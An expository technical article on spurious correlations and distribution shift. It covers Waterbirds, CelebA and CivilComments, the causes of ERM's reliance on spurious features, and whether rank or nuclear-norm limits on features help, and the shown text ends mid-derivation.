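# Low-rank solutions and empirical risk minimisation when spurious correlations shift

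## Spurious correlations, distribution shift and matrix rank

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of an input and its correct label that holds in the training data but can fail once the model is in use. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the usual example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by telling green from beige, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. They call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it held in the past. This definition depends on a judgement about the future, and nothing in a single pooled training set marks the grass as the wrong cue and the animal's shape as the right one.

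Arjovsky and colleagues respond by requiring training data from several recorded environments, so that a learner can detect which cues vary in strength. Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require a record of environments. They limit the rank of the model's internal features, roughly the number of independent directions in which those features can vary, and expect the model to keep the reliable features and lose the others. Whether it does depends on the kind of shift and on exactly what the rank limit restricts.

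### Waterbirds

A dataset called Waterbirds reproduces the cow problem under controlled conditions. To build it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) got the label "waterbird", and every other species became a "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or a natural lake, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set about 95% of birds of each type have the matching background. In the test set each type appears equally often on land and on water. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

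| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The bird is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same in training and at test time. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change. Here, 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 22% of such images in the test set.

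Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, express the same idea by conditioning the features on the label instead of the label on the features. They split the input into an invariant part and a spurious part, $x = (x^c, x^s)$. Between training and test, $P(x^c \mid y)$ stays fixed while $P(x^s \mid y)$ changes. If the class frequencies also stay fixed, then by Bayes' rule so does $P(y \mid x^c)$. The class frequencies in Waterbirds are nearly the same, with waterbirds making up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set.

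The background points to the wrong label in 240 of the 4,795 training images. *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) calls such images *bias-conflicting* and the rest *bias-aligned*.

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data:

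$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction for an example gets worse. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land receive 1.2% of the total weighting. *Weight decay*, also called L2 regularisation, adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ on the sum of squared weights, regardless of which feature the weights are used for.

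*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new data like the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from a changed distribution. A rule that classifies Waterbirds images by background alone gets 95.0% of the training images right, and it would do about as well on new images in the same proportions. On the test set it gets 50.0%, far worse than answering "landbird" every time (77.8%). The rule scores zero on a harsher measure, *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A group usually combines a label with a value of the spurious feature.

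Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, by ERM and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Their average weights each test group by its share of the training data, so it measures in-distribution accuracy even though the test set is balanced. A score of 60% means the network does use the bird to some extent. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the network is trained. *ExMap* reports 76.8% for its own ERM baseline, so a method that claims to beat ERM on Waterbirds needs a baseline trained the same way.

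When Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight decay $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0, worst-group accuracy under ERM fell to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.7%. At $\lambda = 1.0$ the network could no longer fit every training image, and its accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7%.

### CelebA and CivilComments

Two other datasets recur in this literature, and neither is as clean as Waterbirds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, which Sagawa and colleagues used for classifying hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature. The 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women, and only 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both, and a rule that uses only gender cannot beat the 85% accuracy of always answering "not blond".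 Gender alone is therefore a much weaker predictor here than the background is in Waterbirds, though it can still change a prediction when the hair colour is unclear. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The official test split has roughly the same group proportions as the training split, so the problem is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each group.

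CivilComments consists of comments on online articles, and the task is to detect toxic ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared a version with about 450,000 comments for *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that arise in practice. They split the data by article at random, with 269,038 comments for training. At least ten crowdworkers judged the toxicity of each comment, and annotators also marked whether it mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Crossing the eight identities with two labels gives 16 groups. These groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none.

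A classifier trained on CivilComments may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. An ERM-trained language model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group, which is consistent with this but does not establish it. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using identity information, raised the worst-group score to 69.2%. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish several causes of poor performance on subgroups. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation, but CivilComments only as a case of imbalance, because some classes and some attributes are rare. A method can therefore improve the CivilComments score without removing any spurious feature.

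Comparisons across papers also need care. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still uses all three datasets, but its CivilComments training set has 148,304 comments, just over half as many as in *WILDS*.

### Which kind of shift

*Correlation shift* is a change between training and test in how a spurious feature relates to the label. Other shifts change how familiar objects look or introduce new classes, which is called *semantic shift*. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each: a vision system that has to work at night, and one that is shown a bicycle when it has no such category. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a model should still choose from its usual labels when familiar objects look different, but should make no prediction for an unknown class.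 Limiting the rank of a two-class bird classifier does not enable it to withhold a prediction for a photograph of a bat.

The night-time case is an example of *covariate shift*, for which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the standard definition: the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels given the input does not. Taken literally, this definition also covers Waterbirds, because a gull in front of a forest is a waterbird in both training and test, and only the frequency of such pictures changes. We have to look at individual features instead of whole images to separate correlation shift from a change in the inputs alone.

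Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, do this formally. They assume that some hidden features determine the label, through a rule that is the same in training and at test, and that the remaining features $z$ do not. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Write $\mathcal S$ for the values of $z$ that occur in only one of them and $\mathcal T$ for the values that occur in both. Then

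$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

The quantity $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures *diversity shift*, the arrival of unfamiliar feature values, and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ measures correlation shift. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root discounts values that are rare on either side. For Waterbirds the calculation fits on one line if $z$ is just the background, land or water. Both backgrounds occur in both sets, so $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$, and the counts in the table give

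$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} \approx \tfrac12\,(0.609 \times 0.412 + 0.360 \times 1.260) \approx 0.35.$$

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, also distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. They treat diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attribute correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the feature and the label.

Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities on existing datasets and found that one or the other dominated in most of them. Colored MNIST (digits whose colour tracks the label) and a modified CelebA show mainly correlation shift. PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, which test a model on new image styles or new camera locations, show mainly diversity shift. Shi and colleagues tested their rank penalty on five benchmarks, including these last three, so success on those three is weaker evidence about spurious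 correlations than it might seem.

A single experiment can also mix the two kinds of shift. *ExMap* reports that an ERM model's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 44.2% when the backgrounds were removed. Much of that drop presumably reflects reliance on the background, but images without backgrounds are also unfamiliar to the model, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Singular values and measures of rank

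A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer computes the label from that list. Stacking the representations of a batch of images as rows gives the *feature matrix*. Suppose a toy network describes an image by three numbers. The first is 2 for a waterbird and −2 for a landbird, the second is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the third is always 0. One image from each group (waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land) gives

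$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 2 & -1 & 0\\ -2 & 1 & 0\\ -2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The *singular values* of a matrix measure how strongly its rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest length of $Zv$ when $v$ has length 1. The next, $\sigma_2$, is the greatest length of $Zv$ when $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the vector that gave $\sigma_1$, and so on. The columns of this $Z$ are perpendicular to each other, so the singular values are the column lengths, 4, 2 and 0.

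Four summaries of these numbers appear in the literature:

- The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the number of independent directions in the matrix. Here it is 2.
- The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values, 4 + 2 = 6.
- The *stable rank* is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25.
- The *effective rank* starts from each singular value's share of the total, here 2/3 and 1/3, and takes the entropy of those shares, which is 0.637 with natural logarithms. Some papers then exponentiate, which gives 1.89.

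Replacing the column of zeros with 0.005, −0.005, −0.005 and 0.005 changes the singular values to 4, 2 and 0.01, because the new column is perpendicular to the other two and has length 0.01.

| Measure | Original $Z$ | After the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear norm | 6 | 6.01 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Effective rank (entropy) | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| Effective rank (exponentiated) | 1.890 | 1.911 |

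The rank jumps by a whole unit, while the others barely move. In a real network, numerical noise can make a feature matrix full rank, so experimenters usually report one of the smoother measures. Shi and colleagues used the stable rank. Their ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image, but the stable rank of its features on unfamiliar data averaged below 100. Park and colleagues use the effective rank without the exponentiation, so a rank-one matrix scores 0 instead of 1. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

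The nuclear norm is better suited to gradient-based training than rank, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. The nuclear norm is convex, and among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. For example, dividing $Z$ by 4 gives singular values of 1 and 0.5, so the nuclear norm is 1.5 and the rank is 2.

Unlike the other measures, the nuclear norm depends on scale. Halving every feature halves the nuclear norm and leaves the other measures unchanged. If the final layer is free to double its weights, the predictions can stay the same, so a lower nuclear norm does not by itself show that the model uses fewer directions.

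### Features, weights and updates

"Low rank" can describe several different matrices in the same network. A limit on the rank of the feature matrix restricts how many directions the representations of a batch of images can span. This limit is a condition on the data and all the earlier layers together.

A weight matrix holds the parameters of one layer. If it has rank $r$, the layer can pass on at most $r$ independent directions of its input. The features further along can still have higher rank, because networks apply nonlinear steps between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero:

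$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1, and the one on the right has rank 2. A layer with full-rank weights still produces rank-1 features if all its inputs lie along a single line.

An update $\Delta W$ is the difference between a trained model's new and old weights, $W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \Delta W$. If $\Delta W$ has low rank, the correction acts along few directions, but the updated weights can keep full rank and the model can keep every feature it had. Limiting the rank of the update therefore restricts how much of the model changes, but not how much of the image the model uses. A guarantee proved for one of these constraints does not apply to another without further argument.

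### Directions and coordinates

Low rank differs from *sparsity*, though the two are easy to confuse. A sparse vector has few nonzero coordinates, and Barsbey and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of entries that are zero. A low-rank matrix has few independent directions, each of which can involve every coordinate. If every row of a feature matrix is either (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1), the matrix has rank 1 and no zeros, whereas the 3 × 3 identity matrix is two-thirds zeros and has full rank. Rotating the coordinates of a representation generally destroys its sparsity but leaves every singular value unchanged.

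This matters for spurious features because a single direction can blend the bird with the background. The blending does not appear in the toy matrix $Z$, which contains one image from each group. It does appear in a matrix of 20 images in the training proportions, 19 with the matching background and one without, described by the same numbers as before. The bird and background columns now nearly always agree in sign. The singular values are about 9.8 and 1.8, and the leading direction, which accounts for 97% of the sum of squares, is roughly (0.91, 0.42, 0). Reducing this matrix to rank one keeps that direction, including a good part of the background. A sparsity limit of one coordinate would allow either the bird or the background, but not both.

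Reducing the rank of an existing matrix is not the same as training under a rank limit, since training can find whatever direction gives the lowest loss. However, a linear two-class classifier decides using a single weighted sum of the inputs, and a network can always store that sum as its only feature, with rank one. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly show that linear invariant predictors can be written using representations of different ranks, down to a single row. If a linear model can choose its directions freely, then a hard rank limit doesn't rule out any two-class predictor, including those that rely on the background.

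The rank limit has an effect only if the directions are fixed in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that a rank limit outperforms weight decay in a setting where each feature has its own coordinate and training can only scale it up or down. Rank in this setting equals the number of nonzero weights, so low rank is the same as sparsity.

### The proposal

*Rank-constrained ERM* minimises the training loss subject to an upper bound on the rank of the features. The version that Shi and colleagues train in practice, *ERM-NU*, puts a penalty on the nuclear norm in place of the hard bound:

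$$\min_{a,\,\Phi}\; \mathcal L(a,\Phi) + \lambda\,\|\Phi(X)\|_*.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the part of the network that computes features, $\Phi(X)$ is the feature matrix for a batch $X$, $a$ is the final linear layer, $\mathcal L$ is the average loss and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. The formula has no term for backgrounds, groups or environments, so distinguishing invariant features from spurious ones depends entirely on one hypothesis about how well each predicts the label. Waterbirds satisfies this hypothesis in principle, because the type of bird determines the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time. However, a network may well find the background easier to recognise than the bird.

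The hypothesis is that invariant features predict the label better than spurious ones. If it holds, a model that has to fit the training labels under a tight rank limit should keep the invariant features and drop the spurious ones.

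## Why empirical risk minimisation relies on spurious features

ERM can rely on a spurious feature even when an invariant feature predicts the label better. It does so for several reasons, and limiting a model's features addresses some of them much better than others.

### Spurious features that add information

A spurious feature can carry information that the invariant feature lacks. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give an example with a label $y = \pm 1$ and two noisy features. In training, both features follow normal distributions with mean $y$, the invariant one with variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ and the spurious one with variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. If the noise is independent and the labels are equally common, the log-odds of $y = 1$ are

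$$\frac{2x_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + \frac{2x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}.$$

The paper divides by the standard deviations instead of the variances, but this doesn't affect the conclusion that the most accurate classifier uses both features, however noisy the spurious one is. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy and the two together give 86.8%. If the spurious feature then reverses its relation to the label, the combined classifier's accuracy drops to 74.9%, while the invariant feature alone still gives 84.1%.

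Limiting the model to one feature would help here, although it would raise the training loss. The model would keep the invariant feature only because that feature is less noisy. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would keep the spurious feature instead.

This explanation fails when the invariant feature determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives an identity for squared error that shows why. Let $h$ be a model's prediction and $\bar h$ the average of that prediction over the spurious feature, with the invariant features held fixed. Then

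$$\mathbb E\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big],$$

provided that the spurious feature adds no information about the label once we know the invariant features. The last term is positive for any model whose output depends on the spurious feature. The paper applies the identity to deployment, but if the invariant feature determines the label, the condition holds in training too. Using the background then raises the expected loss even on the training distribution, and a flexible model with unlimited data would ignore it. So the other explanations have to come from finite samples, finite training time, or the particular solution that training finds.

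### Geometric skew

To isolate these causes, Nagarajan and colleagues study tasks that should be easy. The invariant features determine the label through a linear rule and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature has its own coordinate, takes only the values $\pm B$ in training, and is independent of the invariant features given the label.

The analysis starts with the *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent with the usual classification losses approaches this classifier's direction as training continues indefinitely.

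The simplest case has one invariant feature, the bird $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, and one spurious feature, the background $x_{\text{sp}} = \pm 1$, giving four points, one per group. With weights $a$ on the bird and $b$ on the background, the classifier must satisfy $a + b \ge 1$ for the majority groups and $a - b \ge 1$ for the minority groups. The solution with the smallest norm is $a = 1$, $b = 0$. It ignores the background even if each minority group contains a single image, so imbalance alone doesn't explain why empirical risk minimisation relies on the background.

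Real birds differ in how easy they are to recognise. Suppose the majority includes some unclear birds with $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, while the few minority birds all happen to be clear, with $x_{\text{inv}} = 3y$. The second condition becomes $3a - b \ge 1$. The solution (1, 0) still satisfies both conditions, but so does (½, ½), which has half the sum of squares and is now the max-margin classifier. It gives an unclear bird on the wrong background a score of zero, which is on the decision boundary.

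Something similar happens in real image data. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight norm needed to fit MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs grows with the number of training examples. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. A small minority is then cheap to fit using invariant features, and the background can take care of much of the majority. They call this gap in norms a *geometric skew*. Let $\kappa$ be the norm needed to fit the minority using invariant features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit everyone that way. For $B = 1$, their first theorem says that, roughly,

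$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

At $\kappa = 0.04$, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. The lower bound gives no information for $\kappa$ above ¼, but the upper bound forces the weight toward zero as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the paper uses the same argument to explain failures in neural networks. In one test, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs on mostly bluish images, with the tint independent of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was greenish. The paper attributes this drop to a correlation between the label and a subtle difference between colour channels, which no one would notice in the pictures.

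Geometric skew arises because weight decay penalises squared weights, so two small weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Shi and colleagues also use this property in their theorem. Penalising the number of features instead reverses the preference, since (1, 0) uses one feature and (½, ½) uses two. But the sum of absolute weights, a common convex substitute for counting, is 1 for both solutions, so it doesn't distinguish them. And if a network can store $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$ as a single feature, the mixed solution also has rank one.

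### Statistical skew

Real training stops after a finite time, and this produces a second kind of failure even in the four-point example. Let $p$ be the share of training examples whose background matches the label. With the exponential loss, the average loss is $p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$. Gradient descent in very small steps, starting from zero weights, gives at time $t$

$$a = \tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad b = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

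The background's weight $b$ settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.47 for $p = 0.95$, instead of returning to zero. It becomes negligible only because the bird's weight $a$ keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$. The ratio $b/a$ is 0.37 at $t = 100$, 0.18 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.11 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. It would not reach 1% until about $t = 10^{64}$.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. Their second theorem extends it to every easy task without a geometric skew. Up to constant factors, the spurious part of the score relative to the invariant part lies between

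$$\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Both bounds are zero at $p = ½$, where there is no spurious correlation. The reliance on the background begins at the start of training, when all examples have about the same loss, so the first step follows the average of $y\,x$. That average is 1 for the bird and $(2p-1)B$ for the background. Later steps could correct the error, but by then the loss and its gradients are small.

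The leftover weight isn't always harmful. In the four-point example $a$ is larger than $b$ throughout, so changing the background flips a prediction only if the background is also stronger than in training. At $t = 10{,}000$ it would have to be 5.7 times as strong. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore changed both the strength of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label in their neural network experiments. They built a control dataset with two copies of every image, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot create a geometric skew, yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to the shifts.

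The first step can also favour a spurious feature. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 2$, the background gets a push of 1.8 and the bird gets a push of 1, although the bird is the better predictor. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training is approximately linear in the weights. In its data model, the network learns spurious features faster than invariant ones early in training. A tight rank limit imposed from the start would act during this period, and it might commit the network to the background before the bird's greater accuracy affects training.

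### Weight decay and the test loss

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Half of each input is invariant and half is spurious, and the label is a linear function of the invariant half plus noise. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious half, they combine it with the invariant half of an unrelated example, for instance by putting a truck in front of the blue background from an image of a boat. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

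Without a penalty, and with many more examples than inputs, reliance is close to zero. A penalty changes this, as a case with just two inputs shows. Suppose both have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the invariant one. With unlimited data and a penalty $\tau$ on the sum of squared weights, the solution is:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Weight on invariant input | Weight on spurious input |
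|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A moderate penalty on the squared weights shifts weight to the spurious input because splitting weight between two correlated inputs can produce similar predictions with a smaller sum of squares. A very large penalty shrinks both weights and makes the model less useful.

With finite, noisy data, some penalty usually improves predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the sample is large enough relative to the number of inputs, and the invariant inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where reliance on spurious features still rises with the penalty. In their experiments on synthetic data and a two-colour version of MNIST, increasing the penalty over a range around 0.1 lowered test loss but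 raised reliance. Tuning weight decay on ordinary validation data will tend to select a penalty in the range where reliance is still rising. This fits the Waterbirds result of Sagawa and colleagues, where much stronger weight decay hurt performance on the worst group far more than average performance.

Turning off weight decay doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli also study *random features* models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the final one. If such a model has far more parameters than training examples, it makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. This implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the random layer is. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation gave a penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious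 inputs, while a nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

Their analysis also suggests that models rely more on the background when its variance is concentrated in a few directions, which is a concern for any method that favours low-rank features.

### Memorisation and label noise

A model is *overparameterised* when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and three co-authors trained models of increasing size with extra weight on the minority groups. Once models were large enough to reach zero training error, making them larger lowered average test error but raised error on the minority groups. This result depends on the extra weight, since under plain ERM models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and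 colleagues also point out, in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, that the case against large models comes from work with labelled groups.

Empirical risk minimisation relies on spurious features because training favours the solution with the smaller norm, which tends to be the one with fewer exceptions to memorise. A model that uses the background must memorise every image with the wrong background, while a model that uses a noisy invariant feature must memorise the images for which that feature is misleading, which can occur in every group. The damage was worse when the majority was larger and when the spurious feature was less noisy relative to the invariant one.

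Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, apply the same reasoning to wrong labels. Suppose the invariant feature determines the true label, the spurious feature agrees with it in a share $\gamma$ of cases, and each recorded label is wrong with probability $\eta$. An invariant classifier must memorise a share $\eta$ of the examples, and a spurious one must memorise $\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$. The difference, $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, shrinks as label noise increases. In a dataset with the proportions of Waterbirds, the spurious classifier must memorise 240 more images than the invariant one when all labels are correct, about 192 more with 10% noise, and 120 more with 25%.

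Their theorem turns this count into a condition on norms. In an overparameterised linear model, the spurious classifier has the smaller overall norm, with high probability, if

$$\big\|w^{(\text{inv})}_{\text{inv}}\big\|^2 - \big\|w^{(\text{spu})}_{\text{spu}}\big\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left side measures how much more weight it takes to use the invariant feature than the spurious one. On the other side, $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorise one. Noise makes the condition easier to meet and more data makes it harder, so a larger sample favours the invariant classifier.

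The evidence from real images is less clear. When Qiao and Low added 10% label noise, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on a version of Waterbirds with two training environments. But noise also lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to the background, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Algorithms that use environment labels to find invariant features were more robust to noise than ERM on coloured digits, but showed no consistent advantage on the real datasets.

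A limit on the rank of the features could make memorisation harder, because storing many unrelated exceptions generally takes many directions. The choice between the invariant and spurious features would then depend on which predicts the recorded labels better. In the model of Qiao and Low, the gap in accuracy is again $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, so noise narrows it. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 25% noise, the invariant feature predicts the recorded label correctly 75% of the time and the spurious one 72.5%.

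### Perfect fit and invariance

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that *interpolation*, a perfect fit to the training data, can rule out invariance. In its model, an example is $x = y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$ plus Gaussian noise. The unknown perpendicular vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ carry the invariant and the spurious signal, and $\theta$ varies between environments. The training data come from two environments, one with $\theta = 1$, and each example is marked with its environment. A classifier's *robust error* is its highest error over values of $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

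In some settings with more dimensions than examples, any learned linear classifier that separates the training data by a given margin provably has a robust error of at least 50%, with 99% probability. In the same settings, a two-stage algorithm that doesn't require a perfect fit can achieve arbitrarily low robust error.

For a classifier with weights $w$, the error depends on $\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$. If the second inner product is at least as large as the first, some value of $\theta$ cancels the signal, and the classifier does no better than chance. The proof shows that interpolation forces this condition to hold. In very high dimensions, a learner can find the signal only through combinations of its training examples. Fitting all the examples from the first environment puts enough weight on them to give $w$ a large component along $\mu_s$. The classifier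 $w = \mu_c$ fits the data and is invariant, but no algorithm can reliably identify it from the data.

This theorem still applies under a rank limit. In these settings, the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples is a single direction that separates the data, so a network with rank-one features can interpolate and still have a robust error of at least 50%. A rank limit could help only if it prevented a perfect fit. Preventing it isn't sufficient, though, since the Waterbirds network with very strong weight decay did badly on the worst group although it didn't fit its training set.

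### The features that ERM learns anyway

A model can learn a feature without relying on it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original test images. These networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the final layer gave too much weight to the background.

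Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network and replace only the last layer. They fit a logistic regression to the network's features on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. The table below adds MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Mean, ERM | Mean, retrained |
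|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

All of these networks were pretrained on large general datasets, which may have supplied the invariant features. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a logistic regression could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When the digit always matched the label, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. The harder feature was still recoverable if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less so if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

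Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly "tenuous". It studies a label that depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative alone, and adds a simple linear shortcut. With the shortcut present, a sample that would otherwise be large enough to learn the rule is no longer sufficient.

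When ERM has learned both features, the remaining task is to choose between them. The retraining step already includes a sparsity penalty that can drop individual features, and the balanced data determine which ones it drops. A rank penalty applied during training is not guided by such data, and if it removes the bird feature from the representation, retraining the last layer cannot restore it.

### When plain ERM is enough

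The theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues also describe when ERM succeeds. In their easy tasks, a linear model stops relying on the spurious feature once both skews disappear. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, look for success in the differences between training domains. In their regression example, a cause $z_1$ produces the outcome $y = \gamma z_1 + \varepsilon_1$, and the outcome produces a spurious feature $z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2$. If the two noise terms have variances $b$ and $c$, least squares gives

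$$\hat y = \gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c}\,z_1 + \frac{b}{b+c}\,z_2.$$

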